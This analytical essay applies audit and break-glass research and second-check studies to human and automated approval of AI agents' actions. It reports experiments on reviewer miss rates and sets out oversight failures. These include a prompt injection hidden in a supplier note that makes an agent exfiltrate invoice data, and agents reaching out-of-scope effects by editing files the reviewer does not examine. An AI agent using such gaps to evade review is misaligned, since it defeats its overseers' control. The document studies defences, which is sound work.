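If refusing a doctor a chart would do 100 times as much harm as letting a nosy colleague see it, the override is worth having even if only one use in 100 is genuine. Optimistic security for charts depends on the harm from refusal being large, because little of the harm from snooping can be undone. If a wire transfer can't be recalled, the unrecovered harm is the whole payment, and very few emergencies justify letting one clerk send it alone.

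In *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle propose leaving almost all checks on the use of health records to a later audit. Software checks only who the user is and a few basic permissions before it opens a record. Medical staff can authorize their own exceptions and justify them later. An auditor who finds an action in the log asks the user to prove that some policy allowed it, and the user answers with evidence from their own log, such as a record of the patient's consent. Software helps the user build the proof and checks it for the auditor. The paper leaves open which actions the auditor should pick.

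The argument for overrides assumes that nobody can write access rules that fit every case. Wang, Smith and Gettinger, in *Access Control Hygiene and the Empathy Gap in Medical IT*, tested one reason why. They gave 164 staff at a teaching hospital 13 decisions about access to records. One group judged each case as an abstract rule, and the other imagined being the person in the situation. The second group was more permissive in seven cases, stricter in two and not clearly different in four. So the same kind of people who would write a rule might later want to get around it. The participants were volunteers answering a survey about hypothetical cases, so the study measured their judgment, not their behavior at work.

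### Four policy spaces

Pure optimism treats a foreseeable exception in the same way as a complete surprise, and it has no place for actions that nobody should ever take. Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, in *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces*, divide requests into four groups, which they call policy spaces:

- Authorized accesses are ordinary work, and the system allows them.
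- Denied accesses are requests that the system always refuses. Nobody can break the glass to get past these.
- Planned exceptions are unusual requests that someone foresaw. The system allows them on stated conditions.
- Unplanned exceptions are everything else. The system grants them and logs them for review, which is break-glass access.

Planned exceptions use two kinds of rule, authorizations and restrictions. A request must satisfy every restriction, or the system refuses it, but it needs to meet the conditions of only one authorization. For example, a nurse may read the record of another nurse's patient in an emergency if she has filled in a privacy form and is on duty. Being on duty is a restriction, so the system refuses her request if she is off duty. The form is a condition of the authorization, so if she is on duty but skips it, no authorization applies and the system treats her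 request as an unplanned exception, which it grants and logs. To make the form mandatory, the hospital would have to make it a restriction.

Reviewers then use the log to move requests between groups. Ardagna and colleagues imagine a hospital cleaner who looks up a patient's type of disease to choose the cleaning protocol for surgical equipment. Nobody planned for this request, so it first appears as break-glass access. A supervisor who sees it in the log can make it a planned exception. If the supervisor finds abuse in the log, they can add a rule to deny it. As the rules improve, fewer requests should need break-glass access, and the remaining ones should be easier to review.

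The model depends on supervisors who read the log and change the rules. It also grants any request that nobody foresaw, because Ardagna and colleagues assume that a delay in care is worse than an improper access. That assumption is usually false for an AI agent with a key to a production database, because an unforeseen request from an agent is more likely to be overreach than an emergency, and a few hours' delay often does little harm. The override condition then supports refusing unforeseen requests or sending them to a person, and keeping break-glass access for people who can say what the emergency is.

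### How many violations an audit finds

Few organizations can review every log entry, so suppose an auditor picks each one at random with probability s. The chance that the sample includes at least one of k violations is:

*1 − (1 − s)^k*

If the auditor samples 5% of entries, a single violation has a 5% chance of being in the sample. With ten violations, the chance that at least one is sampled is 40%, and it takes 45 violations to reach 90%. If the auditor recognizes only half of the violations they look at, the chance of detecting each violation falls to 2.5%, and the chance of detecting at least one of ten falls to 22%.

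Random audits therefore tend to catch habits but miss single events. An employee who looks up neighbours' records every week will probably appear in the sample eventually. An agent that deletes one database probably won't, although the company will find out about the deletion without the audit.

The formula assumes that the log is complete, that picking one entry doesn't affect the chance of picking another, and that the violator can't influence which entries are picked. An auditor who draws a fixed number of entries from a large log gets nearly the same result. An auditor with good reason to suspect particular entries can do much better than a random sample.

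### When the prospect of an audit deters

An audit can also prevent violations that it would never have found. A person who weighs up the consequences will hold back when:

*chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the violation*

Suppose the auditor samples 5% of entries and recognizes half the violations, and an employee who is caught loses their job, which costs them $50,000. The expected penalty for one violation is $1,250. This is more than most people would pay to satisfy their curiosity about a colleague, but it won't stop someone who can sell the record for $5,000. To deter the seller, the hospital would have to sample at least 20% of entries, recognize more of the violations or impose a larger penalty.

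Deterrence depends on how likely the employee thinks they are to be caught. A hospital that audits 20% of entries without telling anyone gets little deterrence, while one that publicizes audits but rarely carries them out may get a lot, at least for a while. The condition also assumes that the employee weighs the consequences before acting, so it does not apply to someone who acts on impulse or sincerely believes the access is justified.

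Penalties can deter legitimate overrides too. If an auditor wrongly faults 2% of the justified overrides in the sample, a doctor faces an expected penalty of $50 for each justified override. A hospital that doubles the penalty to stop snooping also doubles this expected penalty, and will harm some patients whose doctors hesitate.

### What an audit can do about an agent

Deterrence works only if whoever chooses the action foresees the penalty and would be worse off for it. An AI agent has no job to lose, so its expected penalty is zero however many entries the auditor samples. A developer can penalize bad actions in training, but that works by changing the model, not by deterring it. Telling an agent in its prompt that its actions may be audited could also change what it does, but deterrence theory gives no reason to rely on this.

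An audit of an agent reduces harm only if it leads to a correction, so its value depends on how many violations happen before the auditor finds one. If the auditor samples 1% of actions and recognizes half the violations, the first one found is, on average, the 200th. At $10 per violation, the damage by then is $2,000. At $200,000 per violation, it is $40 million. Audit alone can be enough for actions that are reversible and cost little when they go wrong, but costlier ones need a control that acts beforehand.

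Agents' mistakes can be easier for an auditor to catch and correct than employees' mistakes, because 1,000 sessions of the same agent with the same permissions may all make the same mistake, whereas 1,000 employees will break rules in many different ways. If each session makes the mistake once and the auditor samples 1% of all actions, the sample will almost certainly include an example. One correction can then fix every session, while disciplining one employee leaves the other 999 unchanged.

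The simplest correction is to change the permissions. If the log shows agents using a key their tasks don't need, an administrator can take the key away or move the action from "allow" to "ask" or "never", just as a hospital supervisor moves requests between policy spaces. This takes effect at once and doesn't depend on the model's behavior. The developer can also use the logged failures to train the agent or the automated reviewer, but that is slower, and someone has to test whether the new version still makes the mistake.

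The remaining correction applies to the people who gave the agent its task, set its permissions or may have approved the action without reading it. Deterrence does work on them, but an auditor can hold them to account only if the log connects the action to their decisions. In the system that Dekker and colleagues propose, an auditor who questions one user's access can trace it to the person who granted the permission and ask that person to justify it in turn. An agent's log would likewise need to record the standing rule or approval that allowed each action and the name of the person behind it.

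## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

The reviewers in the worked examples above caught 70% to 90% of harmful requests. In experiments published in 2026, people who approved or refused an agent's actions caught 14% to 76%, and the lowest figure comes from the largest experiment.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to compare people with Claude Code's automated reviewer. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so their own projects were not at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

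The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

That is a loss of roughly a quarter of a percentage point per prompt, half the loss assumed in the earlier fatigue example. But the testers' catch rate was so low to begin with that it fell by about 70%. Two months earlier, Turan (2026) had modelled a tiring reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* and presented the result as a reason to study real people. Anthropic's data are a start, but they don't prove that fatigue caused the whole decline, because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

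Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the results when it made auto mode the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in the experiment, so the 89% is not enough to compare the two fully. Even so, a 75-point difference is hard to explain by the choice of a test that favored the reviewer.

At a catch rate of only 13.6%, the prompt for production deletions in the earlier calculation would save about $27 per request instead of $140, which is less than the $34 it costs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but its own experiment gives little reason to expect this to help much if the review is just one more prompt during a coding session.

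### What a person adds to the automated reviewer

A company could use both by requiring a person to approve whatever the automated reviewer lets through. In Anthropic's data, the reviewer missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of those, about 5%. Adding human approval would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If people and the reviewer had missed commands independently, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that fooled the reviewer, or about 16. They caught only six, compared with 137 of the other 937. In the nuclear handbook's terms, this is a dependence weight of about 60%, a little above "high", though an estimate based on six catches is rough. The dependence is a smaller problem than people's low catch rate, because even complete independence would have raised the joint catch rate to only 90.5%.

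The testers judged each command without seeing the reviewer's verdict, so their check was independent. A user who knows that a model has already passed the command would be making a primed check and might look even less carefully. But someone working on their own project knows things that a hired tester doesn't, such as which files a colleague still needs. The 0.6 points apply to commands that look dangerous to anyone who reads them.

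### Why user-written rules blocked less

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much higher catch rates among people with less technical knowledge. The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands, which took about 11 minutes including the questionnaires. The assistant proposed 11 actions that belonged to the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven that were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

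One group approved or refused every action. A second group reviewed only ten actions, including all seven overreach actions, because a model had sorted them beforehand and allowed the other eight. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

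| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated triage | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20 points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than automated triage, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

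The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules (81%). Under these rules, they were prompted about 199 overreach actions and approved 133, about two-thirds. Another 15 overreach actions ran under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

The preference for "ask" explains why the rules added little protection, but not why people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than people who had none. People who reviewed every action allowed only 40% of overreach. If the rule writers had been as strict when prompted, they would have blocked about 61% overall, slightly more than the group without rules. Selection could explain some of the difference in approval rates, because a person who would have refused every request for private data may have written a "never" rule and so seen no prompt. But the rule writers'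 overall blocking rate includes those automatic refusals and is still lower than the other group's. Writing the rules, or something about the prompts that followed, may have made people more lenient, but the study can't identify the cause.

Broad categories were part of the difficulty. A "never" rule for deletion would have stopped the assistant from clearing a promotional email, which the task required. But broad categories don't explain the choices about private information, where every action in the simulated day was overreach. "Never" would have blocked all of it without hindering the task, yet 23 of 35 participants, who couldn't have known this in advance, chose "ask". Participants also didn't reliably stick to what they had wanted beforehand. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never do something and was then prompted about that same action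 under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was small. Only 16 of that group's 35 members come from the original random sample. When Yan compared only people from that sample, the deficit relative to approving every action was 25 points, with an interval of 10 to 40, so the later recruits don't account for the result.

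The study also tested the rules under better conditions than a product would offer, because Yan had decided in advance which rule applied to each action. In a separate test, a model sorted real software tools into consequence categories using their descriptions, and a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

### Showing reviewers the consequence

An approval prompt usually shows one action, but the harm may depend on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and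 only the file's history shows that it contains data the user told the agent not to send.

A November 2026 experiment tested four versions of the prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests caught | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
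| The exact details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version put the user's restriction at the top and a short statement of the consequence just above the buttons. For the invoices, the statement was that the attachment was built from raw rows and would go to the auditor. This version did not label that a violation, so the person still had to compare the consequence with the restriction. Each statement linked to the events that supported it.

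Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. The consequence statement brought no improvement where the violation ran through several intermediate steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version.

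Better prompts also take longer to read and lead to more wrong refusals. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and these rates still held, replacing the short description with the consequence version would add nearly five hours of reading and 58 wrong refusals per 1,000 requests, and would catch an extra 0.3 harmful actions. That is about 15 hours and 190 wrong refusals for each additional catch. A company might accept this for large payments, but it would be unreasonable for routine file edits. The rates would probably be worse in practice, because half the requests in the experiment were malicious, which gave reviewers good reason to stay alert.

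### Plans, logs and warnings

Another approach is to have people approve a plan before the agent starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but the gains in people's success at stopping such actions once they appeared were not as strong. Plan review may therefore work mainly by changing what the agent attempts, and it should not be treated as a substitute for a check on the dangerous step.

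Showing people a log of the agent's work has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the shopping cart held only two. The last study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study of 12 people is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a reason to be cautious about any display that makes the agent's work look orderly.

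Reviewers who put in effort can also miss defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but they missed silent defects because they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed the problem. Some also misread the evidence they did produce. An approval log that recorded "reviewer ran the tests" would have made these checks look sound.

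*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people working with deceptive agents, found widespread susceptibility to deception. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. The advice is sensible, but the study does not establish how much more often people catch deception when a warning interrupts them. None of these experiments isolated the effect of added friction, such as a forced delay or a typed reason. Hossain and colleagues' longer prompts slowed people down but also gave them more information, so the effects of the delay and the information can't be separated.

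### Why 13.6% in one study and 59.6% in another

The testers in Anthropic's study caught 46 percentage points less than the people in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action. Session length explains little of this gap. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions. If their catch rate had not fallen later on, the gap would be three or four points smaller.

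The frequency of bad requests is a better candidate explanation. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command per session, whereas 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, and rare targets are easier to miss. But the testers can't have learned during the session that danger was rare, because they missed most dangerous commands even near the start. They may have expected this from ordinary coding work. Yan's results also suggest that the effect levels off, because people caught no more overreach when automated triage raised its share of prompts from 39% to 70%. No experiment here varied the frequency within the low range where most agents operate.

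Yan described actions in plain language, while Anthropic's testers judged commands, which can be opaque. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, counts 31 that involved uninformative prompts. One prompt was for running a setup script with an ordinary name, and approving it authorized whatever code the script contained. But Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous as written, and its testers were professionals. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding the exact technical details to a plain description raised the catch rate by 12 points. Plain language may help people who can't read commands, but nobody has shown the same requests in both forms to similar people.

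A personal stake in the outcome also seems an unlikely explanation. Neither group had anything real to lose, although Yan's participants could imagine that the bank account was theirs. Higher stakes did not go with more care in the developer survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Its 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. Developers who had heard of more incidents were not more careful either. These are self-reports, and people who use agents heavily may differ in other ways, but the results don't support treating 13.6% as a minimum that real stakes would raise.

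Two other differences may matter more. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers were coding, and the prompts interrupted them. The studies also counted different things. Of the 34 people in Yan's study who had to review every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as overreach because nobody had asked for the call, though many people would welcome it. The catch rate for that action was 12%, against 68% for the other six.

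The 13.6% figure is more relevant to a developer who answers prompts while working on something else. Yan's 59.6% is closer to what a company might get from someone whose only task is to supervise, but it is probably still too high because real overreach is rarer.

### What automated reviewers miss

The automated reviewer's 89% was measured on commands that were clearly dangerous. Its miss rate depends heavily on the test. In an exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, Anthropic's reviewer missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack Claude models through hostile content while auto mode was on, and never succeeded. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with permission checks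 bypassed.

Auto mode does much worse on ambiguous tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for jobs such as deleting old files or restarting services. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open exactly what the agent may touch or how risky the job is. Auto mode let through 81% of out-of-scope actions, partly because the agent could achieve some of the same effects by editing project files, which the reviewer did not examine. Among the actions it did examine, the reviewer missed 70% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. Anthropic had reported corresponding rates of 17% and 0.4% on production traffic. Both sets of figures may be right, because the benchmark's tasks are deliberately ambiguous.

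In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. The reviewers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They were not significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one.

The reviewers usually had no way to know that an action was out of scope. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A typical request was to delete stale files from a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, with details such as the owner and the project, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

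| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Missed with scope stated | Permitted actions blocked | Blocked with scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The baseline differs a little from the first run because reviewers don't always judge the same action the same way. When tested three times on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

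Stating the scope reduced both misses and wrong refusals, which none of Hossain and colleagues' prompts did for people. It also changed the agents' behavior: when Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the scope stated, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Using stronger reviewer models did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's apparent improvement came from the stronger model refusing to give a verdict, which the software treats as a block.

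Some errors remained even with clear rules. Several happened because, as described earlier, a reviewer that can't see query results can't tell whose job a command would cancel. Codex's reviewer also approved actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. In one run it approved 16 of 30 such medium-risk actions, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

Reviewers can also miss harm that isn't visible in the command. The same cleanup command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that it calls. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs each command in an isolated workspace, has a model check what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the changes. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm, compared with at least 35% with six existing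 systems. The system blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. This method works because the system can undo changes to local files. A bank transfer or an email can't be tested this way unless somebody builds a realistic simulation of the service that receives it.

Wang and colleagues argue that human approval is a more reliable guide to what the user wants than a model's inference. They are right that the user often has information no model can recover from the request, as the 132 unstated rules show. But a prompt for every action is a poor way to collect it. In Yang and colleagues' test, a one-sentence scope statement at the start helped far more, though it came from the benchmark's answer key and so was complete and correct. Yan's participants could set limits in advance and mostly chose "ask". Nobody has yet tested how well automated reviewers perform with scope statements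 written by ordinary users.

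## Trials and observation of second checks

In the experiments above, each person who approved agents' actions worked alone. A second person might catch what the first one missed. Hospitals are a good place to study this because many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it. Hospital studies mostly concern honest mistakes, but economists have studied misconduct using laboratory games about bribery.

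### Double-checks on children's wards

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarizes a large observational study of these checks led by Johanna Westbrook, a patient-safety researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney. In 2016 trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how they had checked it then compared the dose with the patient's chart.

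Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses. Two nurses completed a check on more than 93% of these, but only 36 of the checks, about 1%, were independent. The rest were primed in at least one step.

These primed checks made no clear difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. The rates are so high because the team counted almost any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit is possible. Only 231 doses went without a full check, and they weren't chosen at random. If nurses mostly skipped the check on doses they thought were safe, the comparison would understate the benefit.

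Second checks had better results when policy left the choice to the nurse. Nurses asked for a check on 416 of the 1,577 doses where it was optional, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with the check against 37 without. The adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with the check (interval 5% to 46%). Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so priming doesn't necessarily make a check worthless. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, and a nurse who asks because of a doubt may give a colleague something specific to look for. That explanation is only a guess, because nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in other ways.

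Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Westbrook thinks hospitals should stop requiring most of them, and cites a children's intensive care unit in the US that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk drugs. Researchers found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths there over 40 months and 4,417 patients. The error counts came from staff reports, which miss many errors, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

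### Comparisons of one checker with two

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checkers lead to fewer errors than one. It rated only three of them as good, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients.

Some individual results favor double-checking. In a 1992 trial in an Australian geriatric unit, wards switched between single and double checks over 46 weeks and about 129,000 doses. Staff recorded 3.0 errors per 1,000 doses with one checker and 2.1 with two, a difference of about one error in every 1,200 doses. But the researchers relied on charts and incident reports. The Sydney team, which watched nurses directly and counted more kinds of error, found more than 100 times as many errors.

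The best-known simulation trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), assigned 43 pairs of US emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking. Each pair treated a simulated patient in a scenario with two planted errors.

| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
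| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |

Anyone who reads the label can see that a vial is wrong, but noticing a wrong dose may require a calculation. Two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose. Only seven pairs caught it, against two in the other group, and the confidence interval includes no effect. Koyama and colleagues also point out that the two groups gave different drugs. The double-check group gave insulin, which nurses may treat with more care whatever the policy. In some pairs, the second nurse made things worse by reassuring a first nurse who had rightly become suspicious.

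Other simulations had no single-checker group, so they show how pairs perform but not what the second person adds. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025), 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital prepared morphine for a mannequin. The hospital requires a seven-part independent double-check for opioids, and the typical pair completed one part. Between 55% and 63% of pairs noticed each of four planted errors, such as a wristband that didn't match the patient's record. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors made under pressure that a double-check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the step containing the mistake and didn't notice it.

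Hospital records can make double-checks look more effective than they are. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, examined 452 prescriptions in Rio de Janeiro and counted a dose as missed if nobody had marked it as given. By that measure, nurses missed doses on 11 of the 260 prescriptions with a recorded double-check (4%) and on 27 of the other 192 (14%). The first rate is 70% lower, although the paper mistakenly reports its ratio of 0.30 as a 30% reduction. A nurse who keeps careful records will both stamp the double-check and mark the dose, so the difference may partly reflect record-keeping.

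A trial with doctors had a more encouraging result. Six emergency departments took turns using systematic cross-checks between physicians, with 1,680 patients, according to AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments*. Adverse events fell, though the reduction was mainly in near misses, according to 2 Minute Medicine. A single physician often manages a patient's whole care in these departments, so the cross-check added a second opinion to judgments that might otherwise have had none, which is much more than a nurse can add by confirming a routine dose.

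### How a check becomes primed

The Sydney hospital's policy explained independence in detail and included a flow chart, so unclear instructions are unlikely to be the main reason nurses ignored it. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) offers a better explanation. Sutherland, a pharmacist, observed work in three children's units in the north of England for 230 hours and interviewed staff and parents.

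Most medicines there required an independent second check and two signatures. Nurses had trouble finding a colleague, and even more trouble finding one with time to repeat the whole process. So, to get the second signature as quickly as possible, the first nurse would hold up a bottle, name the drug and the amount, and ask the second nurse for a yes or no.

Repetition also made a full check seem pointless. One nurse had given a child the same dose for three shifts and saw no reason to start again: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The nurse would usually be correct, which makes the habit hard to break. Staff also found the rules arbitrary. For example, an asthma inhaler needed one nurse, but the same inhaler with a yellow spacer attached needed two.

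One hospital tried to enforce checking with barcode scanners. Labels were often unreadable, and the laptops were often in use elsewhere, so nurses overrode the scanner and signed by hand. Sutherland and colleagues can't say how common any of this is in other hospitals, but they show how staff can come to routinely provide two signatures without doing two checks.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found many of the same obstacles: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and no second nurse nearby. Junior nurses were also reluctant to challenge senior ones. In a British children's hospital, nurses followed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time. The step they skipped most was the independent check of the dose calculation, which takes the most thought and was done in only about 30% of cases.

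Reminders, training with feedback, and barcode-based audits improved adherence in some of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Better adherence also doesn't necessarily mean that checkers catch more errors, because a hospital that counts signatures could reach 100% even if every check were primed.

### Would independent checks work better?

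Defenders of double-checking reply that these results reflect poorly done checks and don't discredit independent ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organization, makes this case in *Independent Double Checks*. It recommends independent checks for a small number of high-risk tasks and opposes requiring them for every high-alert drug or every child. It cites studies in which independent checks caught up to 95% of errors, which would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%.

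The 95% figures come from studies of drug dispensing, and pharmacies may be easier places to check carefully than busy wards. Other figures in ISMP's table are much lower, including 58% for a second person during anesthesia. Results also depend heavily on what the checker has to do. In a 2010 simulation, nurses with a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when the checklist included a specific instruction to verify the patient's identifiers.

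*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to test whether independent double checks at the bedside catch more errors than checks by a single nurse. The trial involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, working in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair gave drugs under both single and double checking, in random order, with planted errors.

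| Nurses | Errors caught with a single check | With an independent double-check | Adjusted change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 11% more (1% to 21% more) |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 2% fewer (14% fewer to 11% more) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 26% more (11% to 44% more) |

So the reply is partly right. Independent checks caught more errors overall, and the gain for experienced nurses was large. But even experienced nurses caught only 82.5% of errors, well below ISMP's 95%, and less experienced nurses showed no measurable gain. The double-check also took about five minutes longer per set of drugs.

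If a second nurse had caught 66.3% of whatever the first one missed, the pairs would have caught about 89% of errors, 11 points more than they did. Overlapping misses, which the dependence formulas describe, could account for some of this gap, and so could social loafing, the shirking that Sagan feared among guards. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker of a pair. Westbrook writes in her 2026 article that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs, but this seems to refer to the first checker's own performance, since the pairs together caught more.

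The trial doesn't fully support the defenders' argument. It compared independent checks with single checks and had no primed group, so it can't show that independence, rather than simply having a second nurse, produced the gain. Nurses in the trial also overwhelmingly said that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. A hospital could require fewer checks and staff them, as ISMP suggests, but a policy that depends on conditions most wards lack will probably lead to primed checks again.

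ISMP accepts that two people checking independently may both misread a confusing label. It prefers barcode scanning to a second nurse for confirming the right drug and patient.

### Two officials and a bribe

Nurses who double-check each other both want the patient to get the right drug. Dual control in a bank also has to work when one of the two people is dishonest, and the ward studies provide almost no evidence about that.

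Jan Schickora tested this kind of protection in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), using a standard corruption game. In this game, one participant can offer money to another who plays an official, and the official can return the favor with a decision that harms other people. Officials who decided in pairs behaved more corruptly than those who decided alone. In the pairs' messages, arguments about their own profit dominated and displaced concern for others, which may explain the result.

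The experiment's warning applies to pairs who decide together and both gain from the bribe. A bank's checker can refuse alone and may have nothing to gain from a fraudulent payment, so the maker would first have to approach the checker and risk being reported. Players in a laboratory also risk only small sums, while a bank employee could lose a career or go to prison. The experiment therefore undermines the assumption that a second person will restrain the first simply by being there, but it doesn't show that maker-checker controls increase fraud.

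### From drug doses to software actions

The evidence from hospital wards suggests that requiring a second developer to approve an agent's command would add little protection if that developer can already see the first approval.

Software removes one of the ward's obstacles, because two approvers can work in different places, while two nurses have to find each other and stand at the same bedside. The system can hide the first approver's answer and, as in the bank's independent check, make the second enter the details from the original request. Independence then doesn't depend on busy people following a policy, though the second approver may still copy the details from a colleague's message, just as nurses found ways around the scanner.

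A harder problem is that an agent's reviewer often has only a loose request to check against, whereas a nurse has a prescription. Two people could independently check a deletion against the same vague instruction and both approve it. A scope statement, like those that helped automated reviewers, would give them the equivalent of a prescription.

The numbers apply less well to AI agents than the mechanisms do. In the 2026 trial, nurses had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses. Errors would be far rarer in an agent's requests, and rare errors are easier to miss. Even with the trial's gain of 11 percentage points, a second approver wouldn't be worth the cost in the earlier example of production deletions. The expected loss there was $200 per request, so the second approver would save about $23. If the second approval cost $34, like the first, it would become worthwhile only when a wrong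 deletion cost about $300,000.

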